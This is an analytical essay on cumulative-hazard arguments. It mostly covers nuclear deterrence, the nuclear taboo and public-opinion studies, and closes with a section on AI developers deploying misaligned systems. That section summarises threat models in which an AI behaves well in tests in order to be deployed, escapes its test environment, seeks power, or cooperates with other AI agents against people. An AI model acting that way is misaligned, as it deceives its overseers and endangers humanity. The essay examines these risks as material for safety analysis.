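The simplest version of the cumulative-hazard argument gives each nuclear state a fixed chance of using its weapons and multiplies together the chances that each will not. Under deterrence, that chance depends on what weapons a state's opponents have. Suppose a state has a 2 per cent yearly chance of using a nuclear weapon while its hostile neighbour has none. If the neighbour builds a force that can survive an attack, and each state's yearly chance is then 0.5 per cent, the total risk falls to about 1 per cent even though there are now two nuclear states. These numbers are invented, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only when a single state had them.

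*Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a report by the British research group BASIC, calls this kind of dependence "mutual confidence". India and Pakistan each trust the other not to force them into a humiliating defeat or nuclear escalation, because both fear nuclear war.

Dependence can also increase the risk. A new force that cannot survive an attack gives both sides a reason to strike early. If deterrence fails, one state's use of nuclear weapons makes another's far more likely, because each has promised to retaliate. Deterrence may therefore make nuclear use rarer while increasing the share of uses that grow into large wars.

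### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

Waltz concluded that the slow spread of nuclear weapons would make the world more peaceful. He summarised the opposing view as "More is therefore worse" and objected that its supporters listed imaginable dangers without showing that those dangers were likely. He said they also expected new nuclear states to do what existing ones had never done.

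In Waltz's account, leaders start conventional wars because they hope to win with losses they can bear, as France and Germany did in 1914. Such hopes depend on close estimates of military strength, which are often wrong. With nuclear weapons, a leader needs to know only that several cities would be lost. He thought this would restrain new nuclear states too, including unstable ones, since a faction fighting for power at home would have little use for a nuclear bomb.

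Kenneth Waltz's theory gives less reason to expect that nuclear weapons will stay unused than that large wars will be avoided. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of his later debate with Scott Sagan, notes his view that a "few judiciously delivered warheads" would probably bring rapid de-escalation. He also attributed the long peace partly to there being only two great powers, which made it easier for each to judge the other. If he was right, deterrence alone explains less of the record, and China's growing arsenal is a reason to expect less stability in future.

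Sagan, who had studied American nuclear accidents, replied to Waltz in their joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He questioned whether states act as rationally as the theory assumes, since large organisations follow routines and pursue their own interests. He argued that deterrence is stable only if no state attacks a rival that is still building its weapons, both sides' forces can survive an attack, and nobody uses a weapon by accident or without permission. In his view, military organisations are unlikely to meet any of these conditions unless civilians control them closely.

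Sagan thought military officers were more likely than civilians to favour a preventive war, one launched to defeat a rival before it grows stronger. He argued that their training makes them prefer offensive plans and define victory as defeating the enemy's forces, and that they leave the problems of the post-war world to politicians. Waltz thought preventive attacks unlikely because the attacker would have to keep attacking or occupy the country.

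Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. These attacks are evidence against Waltz's expectation, but civilian leaders ordered them, so they do not confirm Sagan's explanation. All the attacks used conventional weapons, and none of the countries attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Sagan also advised the United States and Russia to keep small arsenals and store warheads apart from their missiles, as some of the newer nuclear states do. *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026) reports that India and Pakistan have largely kept to this posture and would have to take several visible steps before they could use a weapon. This is better than Sagan feared for new nuclear states, but safety still conflicts with readiness, because an enemy can more easily destroy stored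 warheads before they can be used.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. This short version of the cumulative-hazard argument is a good reason for caution, but one nuclear war would not prove that more nuclear states had made war more likely.

### What statistical studies find

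Statistical studies cannot measure how well deterrence prevents nuclear use, because no one has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Instead, they test whether nuclear weapons prevent war. They do this by comparing pairs of countries year by year, according to whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that war is far less likely when both countries have nuclear weapons, but that disputes and wars are more likely when only one does. He saw this as support for the stability–instability paradox, the idea that leaders who feel safe from all-out war are more willing to risk smaller conflicts.

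Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, dispute earlier work which implied that two nuclear-armed countries were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other. Using methods they consider more appropriate, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to do so.

The historical record is far too small to support that figure. By 2000, the years that each pair of nuclear states had coexisted added up to roughly 700. If similar pairs without nuclear weapons went to war in 1 per cent of years, one would expect about seven wars. Finding none would suggest that nuclear weapons help to prevent war, but could hardly distinguish a tenfold reduction from a millionfold one. Counting the 1999 Kargil conflict as one war would suggest roughly a sevenfold reduction. Even this estimate is doubtful, because many of the pairs, such as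 Britain and France, had little reason to fight anyway. Bell and Miller's data cannot reliably distinguish an effect of nuclear weapons from chance, so their result does not show that the weapons have no effect.

Researchers also disagree about pairs in which only one country has nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict in these pairs but not more war, apparently because states pursue wider interests once they have the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that this result depended heavily on including every pair of countries and treating them as comparable. When Suh used methods that allowed for differences between pairs, the evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive was weaker, but the evidence that they deter attacks was robust.

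Countries also tend to build nuclear weapons when they already have dangerous enemies, which can make the weapons look like a cause of conflict. Goldsmith (2021) tried to address the lack of good comparisons with synthetic control, which combines data from other cases to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons. The study found only limited support for the stability–instability paradox between India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. But Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Studies that count only direct clashes would miss part of that violence.

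### The threat that leaves something to chance

During the Cold War, the United States wanted to deter small acts of Soviet aggression as well as nuclear attacks. A threat to start an all-out war over a minor dispute was hard to believe, because the United States would also have been destroyed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described a more believable "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government takes a step that might lead to war whether or not anyone later chooses it. He compared this to two people in a boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive.

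A threat to risk war works only if the danger is real. Schelling listed false alarms, mechanical failures, panic and misread intentions among the ways a war might begin against both sides' wishes, and thought all of them more likely in a crisis. He also saw limited war as a way to raise the risk of a larger one. If a government threatens a one-in-twenty chance of all-out war and the opponent ignores the threat, there is still a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war. He also considered a threat that imposes a 1 per cent risk for each week the opponent refuses to give in.

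The possibility of losing control can therefore prevent crises while making those that do occur more dangerous. Suppose a serious crisis occurs once every fifty years and carries a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, for an average risk of 0.2 per cent a year. If better safeguards cut that chance to 1 per cent, but leaders then felt safe enough to have a crisis every five years, the average risk would be the same. Trager (2024) finds a related result in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, using a formal model in which an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons greatly reduces the probability of conventional war.

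Nobody knows whether real leaders respond so strongly, and safeguards may well reduce the total risk. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own cities also depends much less on chance than a threat to defend an ally. But when deterrence works by creating a risk of accidental war, it keeps the yearly hazard above zero, which the argument for inevitability requires.

### Russian threats over Ukraine

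When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned outsiders of consequences they had never experienced, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on special alert. In September, as his army retreated, he said that his threat to use every available weapon was "not a bluff". NATO countries sent weapons but did not join the fighting, and President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be a third world war. Russia did not bomb the supply bases in Poland. Deterrence theory predicts this restraint on both sides.

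The threats had less effect on Ukraine. Its army retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Russia had declared the region its territory. Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at bases deep inside Russia. Russia's published doctrine allowed a nuclear response to attacks that undermined its nuclear forces, but Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

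Ukraine had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. American officials had warned of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia if it used a nuclear weapon, so fear of an American response may have restrained Putin. But non-use is also consistent with his having seen little military benefit, worried about losing Chinese support, or never meant to carry out his nuclear threat.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

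On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and struck nine sites there on 7 May, beginning four days of fighting. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts it as only the third case of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states, after the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969 and Kargil. For the first time, India fired cruise missiles at Pakistan and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at India. Both sides also used attack drones. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

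India and Pakistan both limited the fighting. India spared Pakistani military targets in its opening strikes, and neither army tried to seize territory. There is no evidence that piloted aircraft crossed into the other side's airspace, although the Stimson Center attributes this to fear of air defences. In the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2026), a former Indian diplomat writes that deterrence has "undoubtedly" helped prevent a full-scale conflict since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

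But each side had trouble recognising the other's restraint. Pakistan publicly denied carrying out a drone attack on the night of 7 May, so many Pakistanis saw India's response the next morning as new aggression. India called the response proportionate, but its targets included Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities.

Vice President Vance said on 8 May that the war between India and Pakistan was "fundamentally none of our business". On 9 May, after American officials received alarming intelligence, he called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, to warn that dramatic escalation was highly likely. The fighting grew much worse that night, when India hit air bases using, among other weapons, a missile that Pakistan believes can carry a nuclear warhead but India says is conventional. According to BusinessWorld, Pakistani officials then announced a meeting of the National Command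 Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The foreign minister later said there had been no reason for alarm.

Yusuf and Zeb call most such signals between India and Pakistan "noise", meant largely to bring in the United States as a mediator, and find no public evidence that Pakistan prepared to use a nuclear weapon in any crisis they studied. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he has a reason to present its conduct as responsible. But they also report that during the 2019 crisis, Indian jets of a type Pakistan believed could carry nuclear weapons bombed a site in Pakistan at night, and Pakistani leaders decided to wait for daylight before responding. Less patient leaders might have treated the raid as the start of a larger attack.

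Successive crises between India and Pakistan have also gone further. India said it raided across the dividing line in Kashmir in 2016, then bombed Pakistan proper in 2019 and struck cities and air bases in 2025. The Stimson Center expects future crises to become more severe, although the losses in 2025 may encourage caution for a while. The stand-off of 2001–02 supports Nye's view that crises can teach restraint, since Yusuf and Zeb say it led to the most promising peace process in the two countries' history. The later crises suggest that leaders may instead conclude that they can safely go one step further. Schelling warned against this inference, pointing out that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

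### Opponents who could not retaliate

Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain restraint toward countries that had no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector. Argentina had neither when it fought Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982, yet Britain, which had nuclear weapons, used only conventional ones.

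## The nuclear taboo and self-deterrence

Other nuclear states besides Britain also held back against opponents without the bomb. The United States fought China and North Korea from 1950 to 1953 and lost a long war in Vietnam. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nine years before withdrawing. In October 1973 Egyptian armies crossed the Suez Canal and attacked Israeli forces. In a newspaper article, Schelling (2005) calls those armies perfect nuclear targets because no civilians were nearby, yet the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, did not authorise a nuclear strike.

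Fear of retaliation may have mattered in some of these wars, since several of the opponents were Soviet allies. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, Nina Tannenwald (1999) examined the records of American decisions to find out what else mattered. She reasoned that if only practical considerations counted, officials would discuss targets, bomb stocks and the danger of a wider war. If there was also a nuclear taboo, a shared norm that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable whatever the military benefit, officials would mention it too, either because breaking it would do political damage or as a reason in itself.

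### Korea

In late November 1950, as Chinese troops drove American forces back, President Truman gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using the atomic bomb. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington to discuss it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons not to use the bomb. They had few bombs and wanted to keep them for a possible war in Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Fear of Soviet retaliation mattered less, because American leaders thought the Soviet Union would not yet risk a global war.

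But officials also discussed how other countries would react. One State Department officer warned that even if an atomic attack did no more damage than a conventional one, the world would react to it very differently, because it saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Others had moral objections. Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

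Dean Rusk, then a State Department official, remembered that the air force chief dropped the largest American conventional bomb on a dam on the Yalu River and barely marked its surface. The chief reported that only a nuclear weapon would destroy the dam, and Truman refused to use one. This suggests that a lack of targets does not fully explain Truman's restraint, although attacking a dam on the Chinese border also risked a wider war. His restraint had limits, and in April 1951 the American commander in Korea received authority to use atomic weapons in response to a major Chinese air attack from outside Korea.

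President Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with about 1,200 bombs, compared with 250 in 1949. His National Security Council held seven discussions that spring about using them. He agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. This is Tannenwald's best evidence that the norm existed, because both men resented it and had no reason to invent it in private meetings. It is weaker evidence that the norm would have stopped them. In May the council approved a plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean peace talks failed, and China accepted terms a few weeks later.

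### Vietnam and the Gulf

During the Vietnam War, American officials worried that a nuclear strike might bring China into the fighting. But McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation mattered "very little, if at all". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Rusk, by then secretary of state, privately opposed ever using nuclear weapons first, although official policy relied on the threat of first use. Rusk may have made an exception for a massive attack on Western Europe.

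In 1965, Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, briefed State Department planners on weapons that would use a small nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, with only conventional effects on the target. The planners remained unanimously opposed, even to a version in which the explosion would take place in the United States. If they had objected only to radiation or civilian deaths, some of these designs should have interested them.

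President Nixon seems to have had fewer scruples. In 1969 his staff planned a massive attack on North Vietnam, code-named Duck Hook, and secretly studied using nuclear weapons on the North's railway links with China. After huge anti-war protests that October, he cancelled the operation. Tannenwald concludes that Nixon did not share the taboo but that other people's belief in it restrained him. However, the protests were against the war as a whole, so they would have made a conventional escalation politically risky too.

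Before the 1991 Gulf War, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options, and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told him not to even think about them. According to participants' memoirs, President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones, though his government let Iraq believe he might. The war was an easy test for the taboo because the United States and its allies could win without nuclear weapons.

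### A taboo or a tradition

Tannenwald argues that the taboo made nuclear use less likely, and that without it some state would probably have used nuclear weapons during the Cold War. She does not claim that it explains all or even most cases of non-use. She thinks the taboo grew stronger over time. In 1945 American leaders saw no special reason not to use the bomb. In 1953 the norm made using it politically harder, and by 1991 most officials took the norm for granted.

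The political scientist T. V. Paul thinks "taboo" is too strong a word. In *Taboo or tradition?* (2010), he objects that a real taboo forbids people to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states plan for using their weapons and have considered doing so in several crises. *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Paul, 2009) describes a weaker "tradition" that rests mainly on reputation. Leaders know that a nuclear attack would have horrifying effects, and they expect that a country that launched one would look dangerous and set a bad precedent. Once several governments have held back, later ones do so partly to continue the practice.

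Paul's account better fits Eisenhower and Nixon, who both examined nuclear options and worried mostly about the reaction, while Tannenwald's better fits McNamara and Cohen's audience. The disagreement matters for predicting what a desperate government would do, because if Paul is right, a leader might break the tradition once the stakes outweighed the damage to his country's reputation. Paul saw signs that the tradition was weakening in 2010, when he wrote that the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons.

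In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) treats non-use as a convention, an unwritten agreement that nuclear weapons are different. He thinks the convention works because it draws a clear line. A small nuclear bomb may be less powerful than the largest conventional one, but if governments permitted the use of small nuclear weapons, there would be no obvious size at which to stop. In September 1964 President Johnson said that no nation had used nuclear weapons against another for "19 peril-filled years". Schelling took this to mean that the years of restraint were an investment, which any country that used the weapons would destroy.

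Schelling also found signs of the convention in Soviet conduct. In the 1960s Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, yet they spent heavily on aircraft able to carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless if such a war was bound to become nuclear. This shows that they prepared for restraint, although they may have done so only from fear of American retaliation. The Soviet war in Afghanistan is better evidence of a wider norm, but Schelling relied on the absence of public discussion of using nuclear weapons there and had no Soviet records like the American ones Tannenwald used.

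### What leaders fear from their own use

An actor is self-deterred when it holds back because it expects its own act to harm it in ways other than retaliation by the victim. Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, notes that Paul limits the term to fear of damage to a state's reputation. Michaels includes fear of any consequence that the opponent has not threatened, such as Kennedy's worry in 1962 that the Soviet Union would seize West Berlin if he attacked Cuba. That example is closer to ordinary deterrence, since the danger came from the other side.

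| Reason for restraint | Example | Norm or calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Fallout and damage on one's own side | Fears that NATO would not use nuclear weapons on West German soil | Calculation |
| Loss of allies and reputation | Attlee's visit to Washington | Calculation about other people's norms |
| A precedent that invites use by others | Powell's refusal to let the nuclear "genie" loose | Mostly calculation |
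| Little military gain | The Joint Chiefs' doubts about targets in Korea | Calculation |
| The leader's own revulsion | Truman's recollection | Norm |

Expecting little military gain from a nuclear strike is not strictly self-deterrence, because it concerns a missing benefit rather than a harm. But a leader who expects to gain almost nothing needs only a small additional reason to refrain. The lack of military gain is also the reason most likely to change. Smaller and more accurate weapons reduce fallout and can make a strike more useful, but they do not lessen a leader's revulsion.

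Fear of setting a precedent became important only later. Tannenwald finds little evidence of it before the early 1960s, and Schelling does not recall it mattering in decisions about Korea. This is to be expected if the tradition of non-use took time to form, because there was little precedent to break in 1950.

### What the public would approve

Polls show that American support for the atomic bombings of Japan has fallen sharply. In a 1945 poll reported in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, 76 per cent supported dropping both bombs or wished that Truman had used many more. When researchers repeated the question in 2015, the figure was 31 per cent. But people who condemn those bombings may still support a nuclear attack in the future.

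*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this with a representative sample of Americans. In its scenario, al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and the United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear strike. That rose to about 39 per cent when the conventional strike's chance of success fell to 70 per cent, and to about 51 per cent when it fell to 45 per cent. Many people therefore had some aversion to nuclear weapons but would give it up for a large enough military advantage. Most of those who still preferred conventional weapons were more worried about the precedent than about morality, according to *Where is the nuclear taboo* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2011), a blog post on what appears to be an early version of the study. That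 supports Paul's account over Tannenwald's, at least for the public.

Sagan and Valentino published a harsher test in 2017. Their scenario resembled the American choice of 1945, but with Iran in place of Japan. Iran attacks an American warship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can continue the invasion, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent when it would kill two million. Around 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used it, even at the higher death toll.

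Later experiments suggest that people in other countries share these attitudes. In 2022 Dill, Sagan and Valentino found considerable support for nuclear strikes in Britain, France and Israel. Schwartz (2024) tested an assumption in NSC 68, an American policy paper of 1950, that people in other countries would object to American nuclear use more than Americans would. In experiments in the United States and India, he varied which country carried out the attack. He reports in Lawfare that people supported a strike by an allied or partner country as much as one by their own government. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by a foreign country, although none of the targets had nuclear weapons. If people would react this way in a real war, leaders may overestimate how much a nuclear strike would turn foreign publics against them, though allied governments could still object, as Attlee's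 did.

### Whether surveys predict decisions

Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. They therefore based their own on Donald Trump's statements about nuclear weapons before the 2016 election. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* points out that Sagan and Valentino's scenario included no advice from the Joint Chiefs, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal to use nuclear weapons. People's answers also depend on the question. Other surveys have found that the same Western publics favour abolishing nuclear weapons.

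Evidence about officials points towards more restraint. Michal Smetana and colleagues found that British members of parliament were more averse to nuclear strikes than British citizens were. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War crisis games played by American officials and officers, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Neither a survey nor a game reproduces the pressure of losing a war, but these participants were closer than ordinary citizens to the people who would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

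Individual opinions are also an imperfect measure of a norm. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), published in *International Organization*, criticises the theory behind the survey research. For Tannenwald, the taboo exists in what governments expect of one another, so a country could observe it even if many of its citizens would not mind breaking it. Nixon, for example, was restrained by what he thought others believed.

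The surveys are therefore good evidence that public revulsion is not a reliable safeguard, though they reveal little about how likely a president is to use a nuclear weapon. If Nixon held back because he expected outrage, a president who had read these surveys might expect less of it and so be less deterred.

### What a strengthening norm does to the cumulative risk

If Johnson and Paul are right that past restraint encourages future restraint, wars are not independent trials. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was 30 per cent in Korea and halved with each later war that stayed conventional. The chance that Korea, Vietnam, the 1973 war, Afghanistan, the Falklands and the Gulf would all pass without nuclear use would then have been about 51 per cent. If the risk had stayed at 30 per cent in each war, that chance would have been 12 per cent. By strengthening the norm, non-use can therefore reduce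 the actual risk as well as forecasters' estimates of it.

But a constant 10 per cent chance in each war explains the same record equally well, since all six would then pass without nuclear use 53 per cent of the time. The forecast chance of nuclear use in the next such war is about 0.5 per cent if the norm has been strengthening and 10 per cent if it has not. The American records suggest some strengthening, because officials discussed nuclear use much more readily in 1953 than in 1991. Their better conventional weapons in 1991 could also explain the change, though Tannenwald argues that the stigma was one reason for developing them.

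The norm will not necessarily keep growing stronger with time. According to a workshop report from Johns Hopkins APL, nuclear threats had been declining until a recent increase. Frequent threats could make nuclear weapons seem more ordinary, which is what Dulles wanted.

Nobody knows what would happen after a single use. Schelling asked whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used the bomb in Korea. He thought horror might have strengthened the norm, or the bomb might have proved so useful that other leaders followed. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent while the tradition holds. The chance of another use within fifty years would be 64 per cent if the first raised the yearly risk to 2 per cent, and 5 per cent if horror cut it to 0.1 per cent.

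The history of chemical weapons gives some support to both possibilities. Before 1914, governments had agreed not to use poison gas in war, but both sides used it in the First World War. States reaffirmed the ban in 1925. Michaels notes that Germany did not use gas against Poland in 1939 or Norway in 1940, although neither country was likely to retaliate with gas. But Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, so the repaired norm protected some countries much better than others.

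The chance of a first use depends only on the risk while the record of non-use is unbroken, so the possibility that the norm would collapse afterward does not change it. That possibility matters if the catastrophe in question is a large nuclear war, because a small strike that killed relatively few people could make later and larger ones more likely.

The norm also has little effect on accidental war. It restrains governments from using nuclear weapons first, but an officer or leader who mistakes a false alarm for an attack believes the other side has already used them.

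## The argument that one of many AI developers will deploy a misaligned system

An officer who fires nuclear weapons because of a false alarm doesn't mean to start a war. AI developers could make a similar mistake by deploying a system they wrongly believe to be safe. Much of the cumulative-hazard argument about AI concerns this kind of error. Many developers will have to judge repeatedly whether their systems are safe, and one bad misjudgement might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

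### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

One of the most detailed versions of the argument comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It has six premises about the years to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power, and outdo the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
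2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at a probability of about 5 per cent that all six are true. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent.

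Carlsmith treats deployment as a separate question because people don't always use a technology that is hard to make safe. He notes that people would not fly if engineers could not build reliable aircraft. Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. He therefore worries less about systems that misbehave openly, which nobody would want, than about systems that do well in tests and later seek power in situations the tests did not cover. A sufficiently capable system might even behave well in tests in order to be deployed. It might also escape from the test environment, which he calls "unintentional deployment", so deciding not to release it would not guarantee safety.

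Carlsmith compares developers' incentives to those behind climate change, because a developer gains profit or power from deploying a system while everyone shares the risk. The comparison is imperfect, since a catastrophe would also harm the people who caused it. But one deployment may add so little risk that a developer considers it worthwhile, and over time and across many developers "small risks can accumulate". Many systems could also together cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone.

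Competition can also increase each developer's risk. Time spent on safety can give rivals a lead, so a developer that spends less time on it puts pressure on the others to do the same. If a lone developer has a 1 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system, ten equally careful developers, acting independently, have about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will. If racing raises each developer's chance to 5 per cent, the total rises to about 40 per cent, with racing adding more to the risk than the number of developers does.

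Carlsmith thinks a larger number of developers adds risk only if making systems safe requires care. If aligned systems are easy to build, nearly everyone will build them. Otherwise, a larger group is more likely to include a developer that is overconfident, willing to gamble, or beyond the reach of regulators. Developers that spend less on safety may also advance faster, although he notes that the best-funded and most talented groups may be more responsible. He does not think competition always makes companies neglect safety. Drug companies compete to be first but have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market prevent it.

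### When a single builder is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They define a superintelligence as an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. Their argument does not depend on many small risks adding up.

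Their main reason is that developers grow AI systems rather than design them in detail. Training adjusts billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will try to do. They expect a superintelligence to end up with aims nobody chose and to take the resources people need, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more resources. In the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?* (Bateman and Soares, 2025), Soares says that humanity has "one shot" at this. When a safety method fails on a weak system in a laboratory, researchers learn from it, but if it fails on a system able to escape and take control of the world's resources, they can't try again.

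If even a single developer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, the number of developers mainly affects how soon it happens. Nine cautious developers would not protect against a tenth that went ahead. This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all work that could lead to superintelligence, rather than better safety standards for the companies doing it.

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, objects that nobody knows how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system could defeat humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds one. The second uncertainty matters most for the claim that one developer is enough to cause catastrophe. Billions of capable AI agents may exist by the time such a system is built, and some of them could help monitor or resist it. If so, additional developers would bring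 defenders as well as risks. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side, and that the agents might cooperate with each other against people.

Kraus also doubts that there will be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems able to kill everyone. If capabilities grow gradually, developers may be able to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. The claim that developers get only one chance would then be too strong, though they would still have to use the earlier chances well.

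### Why the most optimistic developer decides

Even developers who want only the common good can deploy too readily as a group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed this for any action that each member of a group can take alone. Suppose N agents are considering an action whose true value is V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent's estimate of V contains a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful action is

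1 − F(−V)^N

If V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single agent has a 16 per cent chance of acting wrongly. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The agents' estimates are unbiased on average, but the agent with the highest estimate decides for everyone. Auction winners tend to overpay for the same reason.

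The effect is much weaker when the harm is obvious. If V is −3, the chance that anyone acts is 0.1 per cent with one agent and 1.3 per cent with ten. Everyone would agree not to deploy a system that they knew would kill large numbers of people, so the curse depends on how hard it is to recognise such a system. A misaligned system that passes its tests could look valuable to nearly every developer. But those developers would then be making the same error, whereas errors in the model are independent.

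Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an explosive chain reaction. He told nobody, although he assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. After war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea. Bostrom and colleagues say this triggered Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Any of the other scientists could also have revealed the idea, so his silence alone could not have kept it secret.

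An agent can correct for the unilateralist's curse by considering that, if it were the only one that wanted to act, it would probably have overestimated the benefits. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and four agents only if it is above 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse applies to every kind of agent.

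The correction is fair, but a developer that does not make the adjustment remains a danger. If nine of ten developers became so cautious that they would never take the harmful action in the first example, the chance that someone takes it would fall from 82 to 16 per cent, and the remaining risk would come entirely from the tenth. A binding majority vote works better. Among five agents, it would reduce the chance of the harmful action from 58 to about 3 per cent.

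Some nuclear forces have required unanimous agreement rather than a majority vote. When several officers on a submarine must all agree before it can fire, the most cautious officer can prevent a launch. Neither AI developers nor nuclear states have such a veto over one another.

### From releases to a yearly risk

The yearly risk depends on how often developers release systems as well as on how many developers there are. Suppose N developers each release r systems a year. Let d be the chance that a system is dangerously misaligned and w the chance that its developer wrongly judges such a system safe. If all the releases are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous system goes out in a year is

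1 − (1 − dw)^(Nr)

If one system in five is dangerous and developers miss a quarter of the dangerous ones, the chance that a given system is dangerous and missed, dw, is 5 per cent. Ten developers releasing one system each then have a 40 per cent chance of deploying at least one dangerous system. With two releases each, the chance is 64 per cent.

These are the chances of a dangerous deployment, which may not end in catastrophe. In Carlsmith's argument, the system must still seek power, and people must fail to stop it. If one dangerous deployment in ten led to catastrophe, the chance of one from ten releases would be about 5 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect nearly every deployment of a misaligned superintelligence to end in catastrophe, so on their view the chance would stay near 40 per cent.

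Independence matters just as much. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems can be correlated even without coordination, because the developers all face the same technical problem. They might also rely on the same test. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a flaw in this test lets ten misaligned systems through, and that otherwise all ten releases are safe.

| Ten releases, each with a 5% risk | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
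|---|---|---|
| At least one misaligned system deployed | 40% | 5% |
| More than half of the systems misaligned | About 3 in a million | 5% |
| All ten misaligned | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| Average number of misaligned systems | 0.5 | 0.5 |

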